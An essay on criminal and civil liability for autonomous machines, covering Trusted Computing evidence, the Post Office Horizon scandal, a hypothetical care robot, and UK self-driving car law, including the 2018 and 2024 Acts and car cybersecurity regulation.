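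They then change the facts. If there are scratches on the locks and signs that a stranger has been in the room, somebody may have planted the knife. If a cleaning company has a key to the room but not to the chest, much depends on how carefully it selects and supervises its staff and how hard the chest is to open. Finally, the owner might have given both keys to a security company that patrols the house, and the company might have passed copies to its subcontractors. Its records show that nobody else went in, so the police can rule out a burglar, but they have to consider everyone who had a key.

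The house represents a computer, the room a program on it, and the chest that program's files. Danidou and Schafer say that lawyers, and arguably the police, have often assumed that only the owner can get into the computer. In 2003 a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, whom prosecutors accused of attacking the Port of Houston's computers. Investigators had found attack tools on his machine, but he said that hackers had planted them using a Trojan, a malicious program that lets outsiders take control. The investigators found no trace of a Trojan, but the jury accepted that it could have deleted itself.

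Trusted Computing makes it less plausible for a suspect to blame a Trojan for an incriminating file, because it is designed to keep Trojans out. But it also gives the provider access to the computer, so the suspect can now say that one of the provider's employees planted the file or that an automatic update altered it. Even ordinary update programs regularly make changes that the owner never sees. Danidou and Schafer suggest that the law could require providers to protect the integrity of data and document what they do to it, much as the police have to record who has handled a piece of evidence. They warn that if nothing is done until a defendant successfully challenges evidence from such a computer, many earlier convictions could become unreliable at once.

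Britain's Post Office scandal was a similar case. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors took more than 900 sub-postmasters to court because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody but the sub-postmaster could alter a branch's accounts. In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, could insert transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Faulty software seems to have been the more important cause of the false shortfalls, but defendants had needed to know that remote access was another possible explanation. Legislation quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

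The same problem could arise with the robot. Suppose its log shows that somebody used the son's account to order a bath at 60 degrees. Before a prosecutor can rely on the log, she has to rule out the care company and the designer, since either could have sent the command or changed the record. Even if she proves that the son sent the command, to convict him she must still prove whatever mens rea the offence requires. He may have mistyped the number, or thought that the robot would add cold water before his mother got in.

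### What does a company know?

Danidou and Schafer come closest to discussing mens rea when they ask what a Trusted Computing provider knows. British law punishes people who fail to tell the police about information on terrorism. Germany's equivalent covers a longer list of crimes, including murder and kidnapping, and carries up to five years in prison. A provider's software might automatically recognise an illegal file on a customer's computer without any employee seeing the result. Danidou and Schafer ask whether this counts as "knowledge", and whether it should. They suggest that the provider may at least have constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it ought to have known. They also think providers might need an exemption from reporting duties that would otherwise be too onerous.

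Constructive knowledge would probably not be enough for the British offence, which applies to a person who has information and "knows or believes" that it might be of material assistance. A company with a million unread scan results on its computers does not obviously know or believe anything about any one of them. But if unread results never counted, a company could avoid the offence by making sure nobody read them.

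A similar question arises if the care company's software filed the alert about overheated baths in a folder that nobody opened. It is then much less clear that anybody consciously took a risk than if an employee had read the alert and ignored it. The better charge might be for deciding to set up the system that way.

Danidou and Schafer do not extend these questions to corporate crime or crimes that involve autonomous machines. In particular, they do not say how careless the operator of an unpredictable machine must be to deserve punishment. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, who reject punishing robots, address this question. They argue that an operator can hardly use a robot's unpredictability as a defence, because everybody knows that such robots are unpredictable. But if knowing this were enough for guilt, using a robot would be a crime whenever it hurt somebody, however careful the operator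 was. They would therefore punish operators only for failing to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

Danidou and Schafer also do not discuss when a company is guilty although no single employee is. If the woman had died, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 would have applied. A company commits an offence under the Act if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor would not have to find an employee who knew the water was too hot, but could ask the jury to consider how the managers had arranged for the company to deal with its alerts.

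## Do self-driving cars need new liability law?

A robot that runs baths falls under the general law, but Parliament has written special rules for self-driving cars. Schafer has written about these cars mainly with Scott McLachlan, then a researcher at both Edinburgh and Queen Mary University of London. The broadest of their papers is the 2022 literature review that mentions Robert Williams's death in Detroit. In it, McLachlan and colleagues examine what legal scholars think is holding self-driving cars back and which laws those scholars want to change.

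### What legal scholars write about

They searched six databases for papers that combined a word for self-driving, a word for a car, and "law" or "legislation", and found 1,395. They discarded those that were published before 2016, were not in English or did not address law or policy, which left 153. They scored each of these out of 12, giving one point for being mainly about self-driving cars, one for being mainly about law, and up to two each for discussing benefits, barriers, ways to overcome the barriers, current laws and future laws. They read the 48 papers that scored at least 8 and dropped seven that turned out to be about something else or barely discussed law, which left 41.

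Of these, 66% discussed how hard it may be to work out who is liable when a car without a human driver crashes. More papers wanted to reform accident liability (54%) than any other area of law. Existing liability law came up in 41% of the papers and negligence in 22%. Crime came up in 20%, including the possibility that somebody could use a self-driving car to commit murder from a distance.

McLachlan and colleagues write that so much attention to liability suggests either a major unsolved problem or an "obsession" that crowds out matters such as privacy and cybersecurity. They seem to lean towards the second explanation, since they conclude that scholars should look beyond liability and that legislators should concentrate on the areas that need new law. But they think existing general rules can cover self-driving cars only in part, because the AI in a car may change how it behaves on the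 road.

The counts by McLachlan and colleagues cannot settle whether liability is an unsolved problem or an obsession, because many scholars may discuss a topic on which the law is already adequate. The scoring also favoured papers that called for new laws, so, as they admit, it is unsurprising that every paper proposed some. The figures show little sign that liability crowds out other topics, since about half the papers discussed hacking and 39% discussed privacy and data protection law. McLachlan and colleagues could still be right about the emphasis, which they did not measure, because a paper that mentions privacy once counts as much as a paper devoted to it.

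The restriction to English may matter too. Germany has held car keepers strictly liable for accidents since 1909, so scholars who write in German about German law may see less need for reform.

### Who should pay?

In British law, a cyclist hit by a car has to prove that the driver was careless, although insurers often settle obvious cases quickly. Several papers in the review assume instead that the law presumes the driver is liable until somebody else turns out to have contributed. They reason that when a car has no driver, the law must presume someone else liable, and they propose the manufacturer. This would give the victims of self-driving cars an advantage that the victims of human drivers lack. A better argument for the presumption is that the manufacturer has the evidence about the software.

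Other papers argue for no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand has done this for nearly all accidental injuries since 1974, and in return injured people there generally cannot sue for compensation. Manufacturers could finance a similar fund for self-driving cars and argue about responsibility after the victim has been paid. However, if every manufacturer paid the same amount per car, a company would gain nothing from being careful, so contributions would have to rise with the number of accidents that each company's cars cause.

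One paper suggests protecting manufacturers from lawsuits in the way that American law protects vaccine makers, which McLachlan and colleagues call "incredible". Since the late 1980s, Americans injured by common vaccines have had to claim first from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Congress set it up because lawsuits were driving companies to stop making vaccines that the public badly needed. The comparison is less outlandish if victims of self-driving cars get a fund as well. But it also requires the cars to be very beneficial, and McLachlan and colleagues found that only four of the 41 papers acknowledged how uncertain the benefits were. The evidence on safety has improved since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Even so, there is little sign that lawsuits are driving companies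 like Waymo out of business.

### The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

In their review, McLachlan and colleagues compare the UK with Australia and say that neither has laws specific to self-driving cars. They were wrong about the UK. Parliament had passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in 2018, and its part on accidents caused by self-driving cars had been in force since April 2021. Two of the 41 papers have the Act in their titles. McLachlan and colleagues may have meant that no law regulated the cars themselves, since the Act is mostly about insurance, and the government had not yet listed any car to which it applied. But the Act answers the question about compensation raised in so many of the papers.

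Suppose a self-driving car in Leeds turns left across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The car is insured and is on the government's list of self-driving vehicles. The software is driving, and the owner is reading the news in the driver's seat.

The cyclist claims from the car's insurer. He has to prove that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident at least in part, and that he was hurt, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a "single insurer" model. One policy covers the car whether a human or the software is driving, so the victim doesn't have to sue a carmaker in one case and a motorist in the other. The owner can claim for her own injuries too, unless the accident was entirely her fault for letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

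The cyclist's own carelessness can reduce his damages, as in any other accident. The Act does not define "caused", which could matter if he had swerved in front of the car and it had braked as hard as it could. If hitting him is enough, the insurer pays something. If the car must also have driven worse than it should have, he has to prove how it should have driven, which is much like proving negligence.

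Once the insurer has paid, it can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. It then has to prove carelessness or a defect, so it faces the same difficulties over evidence as the woman with the bath robot would have. But an insurer is much better placed to handle them, because it employs lawyers and engineers and may have dealt with hundreds of crashes involving the same software. Atkinson (2020), in *Autonomous cars*, an article in the journal of Schafer's research centre, expects more lawsuits, and more complicated ones, among carmakers, software companies, suppliers and mapping agencies, but the cyclist would not have to wait for them to finish.

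If the insurer finds nobody to blame, it bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums. If the owner failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can claim the money back from her. For the victim, the Act works rather like no-fault compensation through private insurance.

### Who commits the driving offence?

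The Act of 2018 does not deal with punishment. If a human driver had turned across the cycle lane without looking, the police might have charged her with careless driving. In the Leeds case the owner was not driving, and the software can't be prosecuted.

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021), a paper on road rules that Schafer co-wrote a year before the review, explains why this is awkward. The law has traditionally kept the duties of carmakers and drivers separate. The carmaker has to supply brakes that meet a detailed technical standard, and the driver has to use them at the right moment. An engineer can follow the carmaker's precise rules without thinking about traffic. The driver's rules, such as the duty to drive with "due care and attention", are vague because they have to cover situations that nobody has thought of. A company that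 sells a self-driving car has to satisfy both kinds of rule, and the vague ones are much harder to turn into code.

It is also unclear who should take over some of the driver's duties. For instance, drivers must make sure that children in the car wear seat belts. The paper suggests that the car could be built not to move until every child is strapped in, or that the duty could pass to another responsible adult, even one who is only a passenger. It leaves the choice to legislators.

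Parliament made many of these choices in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government authorises a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how each authorised car drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, and the crime is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. A car with nobody ready to take over, such as a driverless taxi, also needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

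The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself. The owner in Leeds would therefore not be guilty of careless driving. She would lose this protection if the car asked her to take over and she kept reading after the time allowed. She would also keep the duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as making sure children wear seat belts. She would need evidence for her defence, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the defendant to prove the facts on which the protection depends.

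If a person had made the same left turn, it might have been a crime, but when the software makes it, the regulator has a reason to investigate the company. This seems sensible for an isolated mistake, because prosecuting a company for every bad turn would achieve little that a fine or an order to correct the software could not. But a cyclist whose leg was broken because of the software's mistake may never see anyone convicted. The inspectors the Act provides for could at least tell him what happened, though they are supposed to investigate such crashes to prevent more of them, not to assign blame.

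Schafer does not appear to have commented publicly on either Act.

### What applies in December 2026

The 2018 Act is in force, but only parts of the 2024 Act are. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the rules on permits for driverless taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies will no longer be allowed to advertise a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it. Much of the rest still needed detailed regulations at the end of July. The government consulted until September on draft safety principles, which would require authorised cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The rules on authorised companies and users-in-charge are not yet in force.

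In September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars that Wayve's software drives. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles instead of using the new permits. A licensed driver therefore has to sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey.

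If one of these cars had turned across the cycle lane, the cyclist could not have relied on the 2018 Act, which does not cover a car that a human must monitor. He would have had to prove that the driver was careless, for example because she was slow to brake. British courts hold drivers to a high standard. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, Goudkamp describes how judges across the common law world raised the standard of care for drivers once insurance became compulsory, while still saying that drivers only had to be reasonable. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal even held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a competent, experienced driver after she hit a lamp post and injured her instructor.

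But if the software turns the wheel suddenly and leaves the driver half a second to react, even an excellent driver may fail to prevent the crash. The cyclist would then have to sue Wayve or Uber and prove a defect or carelessness, so he could be worse off because there was a human at the wheel.

### If somebody hacks the car

Schafer and his co-authors thought that the preoccupation with liability meant that cybersecurity got too little attention, and they wrote another paper about it, *Tempting the Fate of the furious* (2022). The title comes from a film in which hackers send driverless cars racing through a city. In 2015 two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked into a Jeep through its entertainment system and took control of its brakes and steering from several kilometres away. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

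The paper examines a 2021 United Nations regulation drafted by the working party WP.29. Countries can make compliance with it a condition for selling a car. The manufacturer first has to show that it has a system for finding and managing security risks across the company and its suppliers, and a system for delivering software updates safely. It can then apply for approval of a particular type of car. An industry standard, ISO/SAE 21434, explains in more detail how to do the work but is not legally binding.

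The main gap Schafer and his co-authors find is that carmakers partly assess themselves. The national authority mostly checks documents, and its required tests only establish whether the manufacturer has installed the protections it described. A manufacturer that knows of a weakness but has no remedy can keep quiet about it. Approval can also last as long as the model stays in production, sometimes more than a decade, and the rules do not address AI that changes as it learns.

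They also found no evidence that criminals had ever hijacked moving cars as in the film, only more ordinary crimes. A mechanic in Australia used a Land Rover app to track his former girlfriend, and a thief in England helped steal over 100 Mercedes by programming new keys. McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint about drones in *The Chaotic State of UK Drone Regulation*. Some councils banned drones from their parks after reported, still unconfirmed, drone sightings at Gatwick Airport in 2018. Local rules now differ, which leaves hobbyists unsure where they may fly. Both papers, which Schafer co-wrote, warn against making law in response to headlines.

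The cybersecurity paper does not discuss who pays after a hack. It comes closest in a passage on exploding steam boilers on nineteenth-century ships. The boiler manufacturer Sir John Rennie argued in 1843 that official inspections were unnecessary, because manufacturers already feared lawsuits and the bad publicity of an inquest. France had introduced safety standards and inspections backed by criminal penalties, and people at the time believed that its steamboats were safer than America's.

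In Britain, if a hacker corrupts the car's software and the car then drives itself into the cyclist, the insurer should have to pay under the 2018 Act. If the hacker steers the car from a laptop, the insurer can argue that the Act does not apply, because an individual was controlling the car and it was not driving itself. People injured by a car thief can usually get compensation from the owner's insurer or from an industry fund, and the cyclist would ask for the same. It is unclear whether a court would regard someone with a laptop in another country as the driver.

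Whoever pays the cyclist will probably try to recover the money from the manufacturer, since the hacker is likely to be untraceable or penniless. The manufacturer might argue that the hacker's crime broke the chain of causation. That defence is weak when the crime is what the defendant was supposed to prevent. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors on an island and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the yacht's owner. A security certificate would help the manufacturer show that it had been careful, but would not be conclusive. Jeep's designers had connected the entertainment system to the brakes, and Schafer and his co-authors ask whether the law should allow such connections. A court could ask whether a reasonable designer would have made one.

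A lawsuit can also reveal weaknesses that certification misses. An authority that only reads the manufacturer's documents may never learn of a weakness the manufacturer left out. An insurer that has just paid for the cyclist's leg injury has a reason to look for it, and can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over its internal records. So the scholars who keep writing about liability may be doing more for cybersecurity than the review recognizes.
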